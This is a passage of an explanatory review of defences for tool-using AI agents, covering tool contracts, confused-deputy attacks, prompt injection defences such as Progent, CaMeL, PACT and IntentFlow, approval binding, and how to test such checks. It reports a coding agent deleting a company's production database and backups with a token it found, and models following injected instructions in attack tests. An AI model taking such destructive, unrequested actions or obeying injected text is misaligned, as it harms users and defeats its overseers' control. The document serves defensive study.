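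Traces can supply details that documentation omits. Several models concluded from the documentation that a calendar search returns a list of events. But to update an event, the agent needs that event's identifier, and the traces showed that the search provided it.

The test used 100 synthetic tools with reference contracts. Given only documentation, the models had a perfect average score for identifying preconditions. They scored 0.77 for effects, on a scale where 1 means no omissions and no false additions, and chose the right risk label for only about two thirds of the tools. Given both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects, and its contracts exactly matched the references for 77 percent of the tools.

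Suresh Babu and Iyer then used the contracts to decide which tools an agent could see at each step of 102 office tasks. The tools returned simulated results. Averaged over four models, the outcomes were:

| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| The five that best match the request's keywords | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| Those selected by the reference contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
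| Those selected by the model-written contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

The model-written contracts were almost as useful as the reference contracts, but the test probably overstates how useful they would be elsewhere. The traces came mainly from correct solutions to tasks in the same simulated environment, so they contained much of the information the contracts needed. When Opus wrote contracts from documentation alone, they revealed the correct next tool at only 84.1 percent of steps. The test also started with a fixed vocabulary, which a company with hundreds of real tools would first have to create.

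These contracts determine which tools are shown to the agent but do not reject calls. Their preconditions mostly concern whether the agent has the information a tool needs. For example, the condition "The agent has an event identifier" helps choose the next step, but it does not establish that the user may change the event. A bank could use such contracts to keep agents on task but would still need its own rules on permission.

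### OWL-S and WSMO

In the 2000s, researchers tried to add preconditions and effects to web services. *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*, written by developers of a language called OWL-S, points out that every input and output in Amazon's WSDL operations was a string. Programmers needed tutorials and sample code to use the service, and no software agent could have used it from the WSDL alone. To fill this gap, Martin, Burstein and colleagues submitted OWL-S to the World Wide Web Consortium (*OWL-S*, 2004). An OWL-S description states what an operation requires and changes, and gives its inputs and outputs meanings as well as types. Its grounding (W3C, 2004) connects the description to the service's ordinary WSDL 1.1 document.

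*Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO)* (de Bruijn, Bussler and colleagues, 2005), a rival submitted the following year, separates conditions on information from conditions on the world. Its preconditions and postconditions describe the data that a service receives and returns, while its "assumptions" and "effects" describe the state of the world before and after. This distinction would be useful for agents now. ToolGate's examples are conditions on information, like "the call includes an amount" or "the reply includes a receipt number". The conditions that protect the customer are about the world, such as "the account holds enough money" and "the landlord has been paid once".

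The groups did not agree on a common language. A related WSMO submission, published by W3C, objected that OWL-S let authors choose among several languages for preconditions and effects, and that its formal properties were unclear. *Web Service Semantics* (Akkiraju, Farrell and colleagues, 2005) proposed a third approach, adding the missing meaning to WSDL itself.

Work on OWL-S and WSMO ceased around 2008. Polleres and colleagues blame this partly on the effort of writing formal descriptions. Too few services had them, so the software meant to find and combine services remained mostly at the prototype stage. This is an insider's explanation, since Polleres helped to write WSMO, and the paper gives no figures for the effort involved.

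### Whether models remove the cost or move it to review

A language model can write in seconds the kind of description that once took a specialist much longer. But Opus's contracts differed from the reference for 23 of the 100 tools. Without a reference, a reviewer has to read all 100 to find those 23. Some of the differences were harmless, since the agents still completed nearly every task, but the reviewer also has to work out which ones.

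The most dangerous mistakes are the hardest to notice in use. If a model adds an unnecessary precondition, the tool stops working in some cases and users complain, but if it leaves out a necessary one, nobody notices until the tool makes a bad payment that the check would have stopped. Successful traces don't help much, because they rarely show which calls a tool should refuse. Suresh Babu and Iyer want people to be able to review the contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share things. They single out the risk labels because risk depends on permissions and company policy.

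Software can do part of the reviewing. In *Trident* (2026), a model writes a policy for each task, and a checker tests it. If the policy fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a specific case that shows the fault, and the model gets a limited number of attempts to fix it. An ordinary tool call must then satisfy both the task's policy and a root policy that the model did not write, so the root policy still applies if the model's policy is too loose. This arrangement is sensible for a bank, where people could write and review a few firm rules, such as the daily limit, and let a model add narrower ones for each task.

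A checker can find contradictions, but it can't determine that the daily limit should have been 1,000 dollars instead of 10,000. *NOMOS* warns that an enforcement layer with no judgement of its own will enforce a flawed policy exactly as written. Surapani and colleagues also point out that if an agent's model writes the rules that govern it, a manipulated prompt can make it write looser ones. *Sapien* reduces this risk by generating the policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material, so an instruction hidden in the plumber's invoice arrives too late to affect the policy.

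Having a model write the contracts therefore shifts much of the work to reviewing them. None of these papers measures how long the review takes, so the time saved is unknown. It is probably greatest when a tool changes and the reviewer needs to read only the differences between two versions of its contract.

The history of OWL-S is less discouraging for a provider that enforces its own rules. The benefits of OWL-S and WSMO depended on many organisations describing their services in a formal language that other people's software could interpret. The bank can refuse a payment that exceeds the balance without any shared vocabulary. It already has code that does so, and adding a daily limit takes a few more lines. Its engineers can write and review the conditions for `pay_bill` by hand, and use a model's proposals mainly to look for conditions they have missed.

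## Valid and authorised calls that the user did not want

An agent can pay a bill that the customer only wanted it to read, even if the bank's server validates every payment, checks the caller's permission and the balance, and keeps a running total for the day.

### The argument from identical inputs

When a payment request arrives, the bank decides from the caller's identity *i*, the arguments *a* and its own records *r*. The bank's rules amount to a function D(*i*, *a*, *r*) whose value is either "accept" or "refuse".

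Now take two Mondays that look the same to the bank. On the first, the customer tells the agent to pay the plumber's invoice. On the second, the customer only asks what the invoice says, and the agent pays it anyway. Both times the server receives the same customer's token and a `pay_bill` call for 120 dollars to the plumber, and the account holds the same balance. So

(*i*₁, *a*₁, *r*₁) = (*i*₂, *a*₂, *r*₂), and therefore D(*i*₁, *a*₁, *r*₁) = D(*i*₂, *a*₂, *r*₂).

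The bank makes both payments or neither. Stricter rules don't help, because any new rule would still be applied to the same inputs for both calls. Even if the bank decided at random, it would accept each call with the same probability.

A real bank can also check the time of day, the device and how quickly requests arrive. This helps it spot unusual payments, such as twenty in a minute. But an agent sends its calls from the same machine at the same hour whether or not it has understood its user, so the extra data distinguishes only some unwanted calls from otherwise identical wanted ones.

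The bank could also require a `reason` argument. That would add little, because the model fills it in, and a model that has misread the user's request will write a reason that fits the payment. If the host's software copied the user's sentence into the call, the bank would receive different calls on the two Mondays, and the argument that it cannot tell them apart would fail. But the bank would then have to interpret the sentence, and customers would be sending it parts of private conversations.

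The argument does not show how often unwanted calls occur. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test by the security company Gray Swan in which, over 272,000 attacks, all 13 leading models followed injected instructions at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. A provider may be able to accept such rates if each mistake is small or easy to reverse, but not if one call can delete a company's data.

### A deleted production database

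In April 2026 an agent did that to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its volume-level backups with a single call. The agent was supposed to be doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing.

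Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a request to delete the volume that held the data. The token was genuine and the request was well formed, so Railway's interface treated it like the same request from a deployment script. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it chose to do so as a step towards fixing something else.

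An engineer retiring an old database could have sent the same request with the same token. The token covered the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens that cover only one project or environment. A token for the staging environment alone would have made the call unauthorised. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

The other choice was when to carry out the deletion. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its programming interface carried them out at once. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. The delay applies to every deletion, so it requires no judgement about what the user wanted, and it gives a person two days to notice a mistake. A bank could hold the first payment to a new account for a day, though this would also delay genuine payments, such as one to a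 new plumber.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server instead, arguing that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because if any of those tools can delete something the user has granted access to, the agent can call it at the wrong moment.

### Paying a forged invoice

Suppose a fraudster sends the customer an invoice that looks like the plumber's but has a different account number. The customer saves it and tells the agent to pay the plumber's invoice. The agent has the original `transfer` tool, which accepts any eight-digit account. It reads the invoice and sends 120 dollars to the fraudster. The invoice contains no hidden instruction, and a human bookkeeper might have made the same payment.

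Every check at the bank passes. The account number has eight digits, the customer owns the paying account, and the amount is within the balance and the daily limit. Afterwards the ledger contains exactly one new payment of 120 dollars, so the postcondition holds too. Here is how some further safeguards would handle the forged invoice and a genuine one:

| Added safeguard | Genuine invoice | Forged invoice |
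|---|---|---|
| None | Plumber paid | Fraudster paid |
| The tool pays only saved payees | Plumber paid | Plumber paid |
| The customer confirms the amount and account number | Plumber paid | Fraudster paid, unless the customer notices |
| The host blocks account numbers that came from a file | Blocked | Blocked |
| The host compares the number with the plumber's saved account | Plumber paid | Blocked |

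With a payee list, the customer may still pay for work that nobody did, but the money goes to the real plumber, who can return it. The list doesn't help the first time the customer pays someone.

A confirmation helps only if the customer knows the plumber's account number or looks it up. A better confirmation would show information that was not on the invoice, such as the name on the receiving account and a warning that the customer has never paid that account before.

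The host can use a record of the number's origin to see that the number needs checking against another source, but the record can't distinguish the two invoices, because both numbers came from a file.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers studied a similar problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler with permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

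A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to misuse authority it legitimately holds. In Hardy's example, the compiler had the right to change a billing file that the user had no right to change. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and its own licence to write in the directory. The compiler had no way to use only the user's authority for the file the user had named.

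Hardy concluded that computers needed capabilities. If users had to give the compiler a token that both identified a file and carried permission to write to it, only users who already had permission to write to the billing file could give the compiler a token for it.

The agent is in the compiler's position. It has authority over the customer's account, which the fraudster lacks, and it uses that authority with a value the fraudster supplied. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused-deputy problem and recommend keeping two records and using both to decide on each call. One shows who passed authority to whom, which here is the customer to the agent. The other shows where information came from, which for the `to_account` argument is the fraudster's invoice. The bank has at most the first record.

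Capabilities alone would not have stopped the forged invoice, because the customer did want the agent to have permission to make a payment. The problem was that the forger had chosen the recipient. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines freedom from attacks of this kind and relates it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted data must not influence anything it is not permitted to influence.

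### Harmless calls to different providers

An agent can also do harm by combining calls that are harmless on their own. Suppose a customer keeps a tax return with a storage company and belongs to a public forum. The agent reads the tax return and posts its contents on the forum. The storage company receives an ordinary request from the file's owner to read it, and the forum receives an ordinary request from a member to post text. Neither company has the other's records, but the host has both because the text passes through it.

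*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) examines well-formed calls that disclose information without authority, and proposes a monitor that checks each call before the tool runs. A developer registers each tool's destination and the arguments it may receive. Protected items carry labels for their source and permitted uses, and the purpose comes from the current task.

The monitor can also follow calculated values, but only if someone has registered the calculation in advance. For example, a program may calculate a premium from a customer's income, and the premium may be used only for financing. The monitor then blocks a marketing call that contains the premium, even though the call doesn't contain the income. But if the model writes that the customer "earns more than most people in town", the monitor will not connect the phrase with the income figure.

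### Permissions limited to the task

The bank's token may permit any household payment, even when the user has asked only to pay the plumber. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns each user request into permission rules on tool names and arguments, written in JSON Schema, before the agent reads any outside material. For the plumber, the rules might allow `pay_bill` only with the payee "plumber". A program between the agent and its tools then blocks any call that no rule allows.

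For some tasks, the agent learns what is needed only after it starts work. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and the list includes summarising the user's recent emails and posting the summary to Slack. The model can therefore propose new rules after a tool returns a result. The result may contain an injected instruction, so a second program checks each proposal.

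Let A(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. If A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*), the new policy *P*′ allows nothing that the old one didn't, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. The comparison is made by an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It works only on the rules, so persuasive text in an email can't affect the result.

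Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, with an attacker's instructions hidden in some of the data. ASB covers ten other kinds of agent. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

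In those runs, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, keeping the first policy unchanged let 2.5 percent of attacks succeed, and careful human review of the policies reduced this to zero. Only 6 percent of the policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few questions to answer.

The Progent paper's AgentDojo results leave out two attacks that try to make the agent choose a different but legitimate hotel. The paper reasonably says that a person could not detect such attacks. It also says that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within a task's own permissions, but a provider can't stop those calls either.

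Paying the forged invoice is one such call, and automatic narrowing could make it look safer. Suppose the first policy allows a transfer to any account because the customer's request doesn't give a number. After reading the invoice, the model proposes allowing transfers only to the account printed on it. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect without approval, and the fraudster becomes the only permitted recipient. If the first policy had allowed no transfers, the same proposal would have expanded the policy, and the customer would have had a chance to refuse it.

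### Approval bound to exact arguments

When a host asks the customer to approve a payment, it must make sure that the payment it later sends is the one the customer approved. If it records only that the customer approved "a transfer", the agent can change the amount or the recipient afterwards. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* ties each confirmation to a hash of the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the confirmation.

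*tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, details how to tie each approval to a single call. The host puts the arguments into a standard form, hashes them and attaches the hash to an approval that works only once. Just before sending the call, it computes the hash again and marks the approval as used. If the model requests a search and a payment together, each needs its own approval. The approval also names the server, so a different server with a tool of the same name can't use it.

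Das puts this check in the host's MCP client because every server's calls pass through it. The draft applies the same rule to agents that operate web pages, where the hash must cover the form's values, not the model's description of the button it is about to click. A host that can't read those values must refuse or ask. The draft is one person's proposal and reports no experiment, but the mechanism uses standard cryptography and should add little delay.

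Asking for approval does not help if the person giving it misses the problem. If a customer approves the account number on the forged invoice, the host sends exactly the call the customer approved. Someone who receives twenty requests a day may also stop reading them, so a host should request approval only for calls that could do real damage.

### Recording where each value came from

The CaMeL design (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted material away from the model that chooses the tool calls. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't call tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, records where each value came from, and applies security rules before each call.

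A simplified plan for paying the plumber might look like this:

```python
invoice = read_file("plumber_invoice.pdf")
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number.", invoice)
amount = quarantined_model("Find the amount in cents.", invoice)
transfer(from_account=household, to_account=account, amount_cents=amount)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before any model reads the invoice. If the invoice contains an instruction to email the customer's bank statements to someone, no email is sent, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. But the invoice still determines the value of `account`. The interpreter records that this value came from a file, so a rule can stop the transfer or make the host ask the customer first.

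This design needs more from a tool's contract than an ordinary agent does. The plan has to extract values from results that the model hasn't seen, so the model must know the format of those results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add return formats to the tool descriptions in both of its benchmarks. Providers can publish these formats as output schemas, which MCP permits but does not require.

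The rules also need to distinguish between a call's arguments. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page should determine the body of the email, but not the recipient. In an attack, the page determines both. A monitor that checks only whether any outside data influenced the call gets the same result in both cases, so it must either block the wanted email or allow the attack. The earlier argument from identical inputs applies here because the monitor does not record which parts of the call the data influenced.

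The PACT system assigns a role to each argument of a tool call. An account number or an email address is a target, which must come from the user or a more trusted source. The body of a message is content, which may come from anywhere. PACT tracks a value's origins as it passes through other tools, so summarising a web page does not make its text trusted.

PACT's default rules would block the account number on the plumber's genuine invoice as well as the one on the forged invoice, since both come from outside. The design allows exceptions, in which a trusted procedure certifies a value for a particular role. A lookup in the bank's payee list could be such a procedure.

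All of this depends on correct labels. Fan and colleagues had software label 20 real MCP tools, and it got 87.1 percent of the roles and 77.4 percent of the origins right. In a separate test where every target was labelled as content, the system stopped only 40 percent of attacks.

Origins are hard to trace because a model can act on a text without copying any of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a benchmark of 400 scenarios for testing how well tools trace them. Its own tool, NeuroTaint, scored 0.928 on a scale where 1 means no missed connections and no false ones, while the earlier system FIDES scored 0.522. NeuroTaint examines records of completed runs, so it can't stop a bad payment, though it can help explain one afterwards.

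### What origin tracking costs in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Later comparisons by the developers of rival systems found a much higher cost. One is by Fan and colleagues, and the other is in *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a monitor that leaves the agent's usual loop of calls and results in place. Both used AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks:

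| Comparison | Defence | Tasks completed, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini | None | 58 |
| | CaMeL | 30 |
| | PACT | 45 |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 29 |
| | Progent | 59 |
| | SecureClaw | 59 |

CaMeL stopped every attack in both comparisons, and PACT stopped every attack with GPT-4o-mini. Progent let through 20 more of the 629 attacks than SecureClaw.

The loss in performance also varies greatly with the model and the task. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints earlier figures in which CaMeL completed 81.4 percent of office tasks with o4-mini-high but only 1.4 percent of travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only one attack succeeded in 1,926 trials across the two models. Limiting delegation outside the model, as *Bounded Agents* does, lowered performance by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

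Newer models still complete fewer tasks under CaMeL. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL and their own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four such models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. ELBA completed about 15 percent more tasks than CaMeL when neither applied rules on data origin, and roughly twice as many when both did. Zhou et al. attribute CaMeL's lower scores to its separation of tool calls from data.

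In ELBA, the model writes programs in Haskell, a strictly typed language, and a type checker rejects forbidden programs before they run. At the bank, a developer could define a type `SavedPayee` that only the payee lookup can produce, and make `transfer` accept only that type. A program that tried to pay an account number taken from an invoice would then fail the type check.

All four models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's Slack attacks even without rules. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worse case, in which a model obeys any attack it reads. Up to 42 percent of the attacks succeeded without rules, and none with them. But the rules also reduced the number of tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 completed under attack from 523 to 351 out of 735.

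Blocking calls makes the agent abandon some tasks, even when nobody is attacking the user. That may be acceptable for payments and deletions, but probably not for an agent that only looks up public information. A host could also ask the user about a blocked call instead of abandoning the task, which would save some of these tasks but require the user to answer more questions.

### Comparing a value with the user's request

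A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on the address's origin accepts it because the directory is trusted.

The IntentFlow system first extracts from the request what the user authorised, such as a recipient or a file. It uses a hand-written list to translate phrases like "my manager" into addresses, then compares the result with the call's arguments. The main tests gave IntentFlow the correct reading of each request, so they measure the comparison more than the extraction.

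In 50 cases where a trusted source supplied a wrong value, a check on the value's origin alone let all 50 calls through. IntentFlow stopped all of them and allowed all 50 matching ordinary tasks. A simplified imitation of CaMeL also stopped the 50 bad calls, but it blocked 16 of the ordinary tasks because it required each value to appear word for word in the request.

IntentFlow could catch the forged invoice if the plumber's account number were already on its list, because the number in the call would not match. This is the same check as the bank's payee list, but done in the host, and it also requires an entry for the plumber. When the user's intent is unclear, IntentFlow can block the call or ask the user. In a test with 30 ordinary requests to online services, it completed 14 without asking and 28 when it could ask. The simulated user always answered correctly, but a customer looking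 at a convincing forgery might not.

In IntentFlow's main test, 24 of 200 attacks still succeeded. Each changed the subject of an email, the description of a calendar event or the contents of a file. A checker can compare an account number with a saved one, but a user who asks an agent to write an email has not said what the subject line should be.

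## Testing how much the checks stop

To find out how much harm these checks prevented, a bank needs someone to label the calls its agents proposed, including the ones that went through. A log of rejected calls isn't enough on its own, however long it gets.

### 1,000 calls and two checks

Suppose agents propose 1,000 calls to the bank, and reviewers who can see the users' requests sort them as follows (the figures are invented):

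| Label | Calls | Stopped by the schema | Stopped by authorisation | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid but unauthorised | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Authorised but unwanted | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Wanted | 850 | 0 | 0 | 850 |

The schema rejects 100 of the 150 faulty calls and passes the 50 that are valid. Authorisation, which here includes the rules on balances and daily totals, stops 30 of those 50, and the other 20 go through. The bank could truthfully report that its checks stopped 87 percent of faulty calls (130 of 150), but they stopped only 60 percent of the valid ones.

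Only some of the 100 rejections prevent a loss. The schema rejects a call that pays the plumber "120 dollars", even though the user wanted that payment. It also rejects a call for 900 dollars based on a misread invoice, and that rejection prevents a loss.

The rejection rate can therefore change while the risk stays the same. If customers switch to a model that makes 10 invalid calls instead of 100, the schema's rejection rate falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent, but the same 20 unwanted calls still go through. The whole-dollar rule would raise the rate without reducing the largest possible loss. If hosts start using constrained generation and it changes five of the 100 invalid calls into payments to the wrong saved payee, 25 unwanted calls go through, even if the schema rejects nothing.

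*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap between rejections and harm. The researchers built a program that checks each call against a formal policy before the call runs, and tested it with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Over two rounds of tasks, the program stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 551 did not fit the tool interface, nearly all because phone-company agents tried to use tools on the customer's own device. A schema check alone would have let the other 1,151 through.

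In a round without the program, the researchers found only 33 forbidden calls that had changed anything, a count they treat as a minimum. Some of the 1,702 stopped calls were repeats by agents that had just been refused, and many others would probably have failed or had no effect.

### Prose against schemas

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested whether a model makes fewer errors when it is given a schema. They described the same tools in prose, in JSON Schema, and in JSON Schema with detailed error messages for invalid calls. They generated all three versions from one master contract, so each contained the same rules.

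The model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, had to diagnose faults in simulated software from logs, settings and code within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. The researchers used eight tasks and three random seeds, for a total of 288 runs, and excluded 12 that timed out. They counted a valid call as unproductive if it did not fit any sequence of calls they had accepted as a solution to the task.

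| Average per run | Prose | JSON Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Valid but unproductive calls | 0.93 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 |

The detailed error messages did not change any of these averages.

Unproductive calls more than tripled with the schema, which could happen even if the model's choices got no worse, because only valid calls can count as unproductive. If the model searches the wrong log and leaves out a required field, the call counts as invalid. If the schema gets the model to fill in that field, the same search counts as unproductive instead.

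A rough calculation suggests that this explains most of the change. Runs averaged about seven steps. If the model made a call at every step and no call counted twice, about 1.6 calls per run were valid with prose, and 1.47 of those failed or were unproductive. With schemas, about 3.3 were valid and 3.03 of those were unproductive. So the model wasted roughly nine in ten of its valid calls in both cases.

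The study shows that a schema can reduce format errors in a very weak model. It can't show whether fewer format errors lead to more completed tasks, because this model never completed one. The 276 runs also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Sigdel and Baral used deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so the three seeds may largely have repeated one another. They call the study a pilot and limit their claims to this model.

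Format errors can hide other errors in small models' output. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Of 658 failed attempts, 588 ended because the software could not recover usable JSON from the output, and only 3 ended because of a wrong value. But the evaluator recorded only the first error in each attempt, so it could not detect wrong values in output it had failed to read.

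*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a more direct estimate of how many repaired calls are correct. When constrained generation forced Qwen3-8B's output to fit the schema, the share of well-formed calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5. So probably about one in three of the newly valid calls was also correct. Llama and Mistral models whose calls were already well formed gained nothing.

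### The errors of stronger models

Many stronger models make few invalid calls, so a validator has little to reject. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEscapeBench*, gave sixteen models puzzles that required chains of unfamiliar tools. On puzzles with 20 linked parts, the three best models rarely left out a required argument, but they still failed many puzzles:

| Model | Calls per puzzle | Missing arguments per puzzle | Puzzles failed |
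|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101 | 0.3 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 151 | 0.5 | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 214 | 1.1 | 47% |

Their main difficulty was carrying results correctly from one call to the next. MiniMax-M2, a weaker model, left out 13.4 required arguments per puzzle, so a validator would still reject many of its calls.

When *Agent Seer* sorted faulty calls by their worst fault, 223 had a wrong value, 35 had a format error, 31 had a type error and 16 had a missing field. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), none of the 74 analysed failures by Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 involved tool use. Most were reasoning errors, and the models often found the right documents but calculated from the wrong basis. At the bank, such an error would produce a valid payment for the wrong amount.

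The evidence is less clear for harder tools. In *TOBench* (2026), which uses real MCP tools in tasks involving several kinds of media, wrong tools and invalid arguments were still the most common obstacle, although stronger models made fewer schema mistakes. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including the GPT-5.6 family, but scored each task only as right or wrong, so its results don't show how many calls a validator would have rejected.

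A wrong value that fits the schema can make a task fail. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first call to such a value, for example Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly. The seven models tested were older, so current models may recover more often.

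As in Chethan's factory test, a list of allowed values can prevent errors without rejecting anything. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had twelve models query live commercial services. One service searched for people by department and accepted at least 18 department names, but its description gave only "executive" as an example. On tasks where the obvious name was not on the service's list, all 88 attempts failed, and the service returned an empty result that looked like a successful search. When the researchers put the accepted names in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed this way.

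Across all the services in that experiment, only 3 of 395 calls used a value outside the new lists. The models mostly read the list and chose from it, so counting rejections would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

Li and colleagues also sent deliberately altered calls to services from 27 vendors. All 111 calls that broke a rule in the schema returned an error. When the rule was stated only in prose, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. The first result is close to true by definition, because a schema validator in front of the services produced 110 of the 111 errors. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company that runs this validator. The second result is more informative because it shows how often the services themselves failed to catch violations of rules missing from the schema.

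### ToolContractGate's 45 cases

A contract can cover more than arguments. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that compares each call with a reviewed contract in ten ways. It checks that the contract exists, the caller uses an allowed version, the tool's name matches, the caller has the required permissions, and the arguments fit the schema. It also compares the call's size and its declared side effects, confirmation and audit class (how sensitive the call is for logging) with what the contract allows.

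The tenth check tests whether a contract's source file has changed. Each contract comes from a file that describes the service's interface in OpenAPI, a widely used format for web interfaces. When the program starts, it hashes the file and blocks calls under that contract if the result differs from a stored hash. It doesn't detect later edits until it restarts.

Gupta tested the program on 45 constructed cases:

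| Checks in use | Unsafe cases caught, out of 35 | Safe cases blocked, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Schema only | 8 | 0 |
| All ten | 35 | 0 |

Of the 35 calls counted as "caught", the program blocks 29 and holds three for review. The other three are oversized calls that receive only a warning and would still go ahead.

The perfect score measures how well the contract covers its own fields, because Gupta built the unsafe cases by breaking those fields. Four calls name the wrong tool, four lack a permission, three use an old version, and so on. A check that compares a field should catch a case that breaks it, unless the code has a bug. The test therefore shows that the code works and that the fields other than the schema catch faults that a schema can't. It doesn't show how often agents make these unsafe calls, or how many harmful calls break none of the fields. No case tested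 the fingerprint, so turning that check off made no difference.

Some of the checks also rely on what the caller declares. Under a read-only contract, the program blocks a call that the caller declares destructive, but it skips the check if the declaration is missing. Like a pinned tool definition, the contract gives no warning if the code behind the tool changes.

The evaluator also depends on the host to stop calls, because it only returns a decision. Even when the decision is to block, the reply has the standard HTTP success code, so a host that checks only that code would let the call through.

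Ten safe cases are too few to show that the checks rarely block safe calls. Even if the ten were a random sample of ordinary calls, zero wrong blocks would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

### A test procedure

The bank could test its own checks in six steps:

1. Collect the calls that agents propose in a copy of the system with invented accounts. Include ordinary requests as well as attacks, and save the user's request and the state of the account with each call.
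2. Have two people independently label each call as invalid, valid but unauthorised, authorised but unwanted, or wanted. For the first two groups, they should also note whether the user wanted the action and what the call would have done without the check.
3. Run the saved calls through each check alone, and then through all of them together.
4. Count the harmful calls stopped and the useful calls blocked, and add up the money involved in each group.
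5. Turn the checks on in the copy, run the tasks again, and count how often an agent follows a rejected call with a correct one.
6. In real use, let each new check record its decisions for a while before it blocks anything. Keep the existing limits on during this trial.

The labels should come from the calls and the account records, because an agent's final answer can be misleading. In Gurram's experiment, three language models that judged the answers estimated the effect of the wrong argument at 2.5 percentage points, while a program that checked the calls and their results found an effect of 22 points. The reference solutions also need checking. Gurram found that 360 of 945 contradicted the user's request.

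Running each check alone can reveal a bad one that a combined score would hide. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, did this with five rules for simulated airline agents. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided that action. They also measured how the share of completed tasks changed when they removed each rule from the full set:

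| What the rule checks | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Change when removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer may cancel | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Whether the agent has read the record first | 70 | 20 | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 2 | 40 | +3 |
| Limits on the cheapest tickets | 15 | 3 | +6 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 0 | +4 |

Overall, 80 percent of the five rules' blocks were correct, but the baggage rule's blocks were nearly always wrong. The passenger rule's blocks were all correct, yet agents completed slightly more tasks without it. That difference may be chance, or the agents may not have known what to do after a block. On one task, an agent kept running into a rule and never found an allowed solution.

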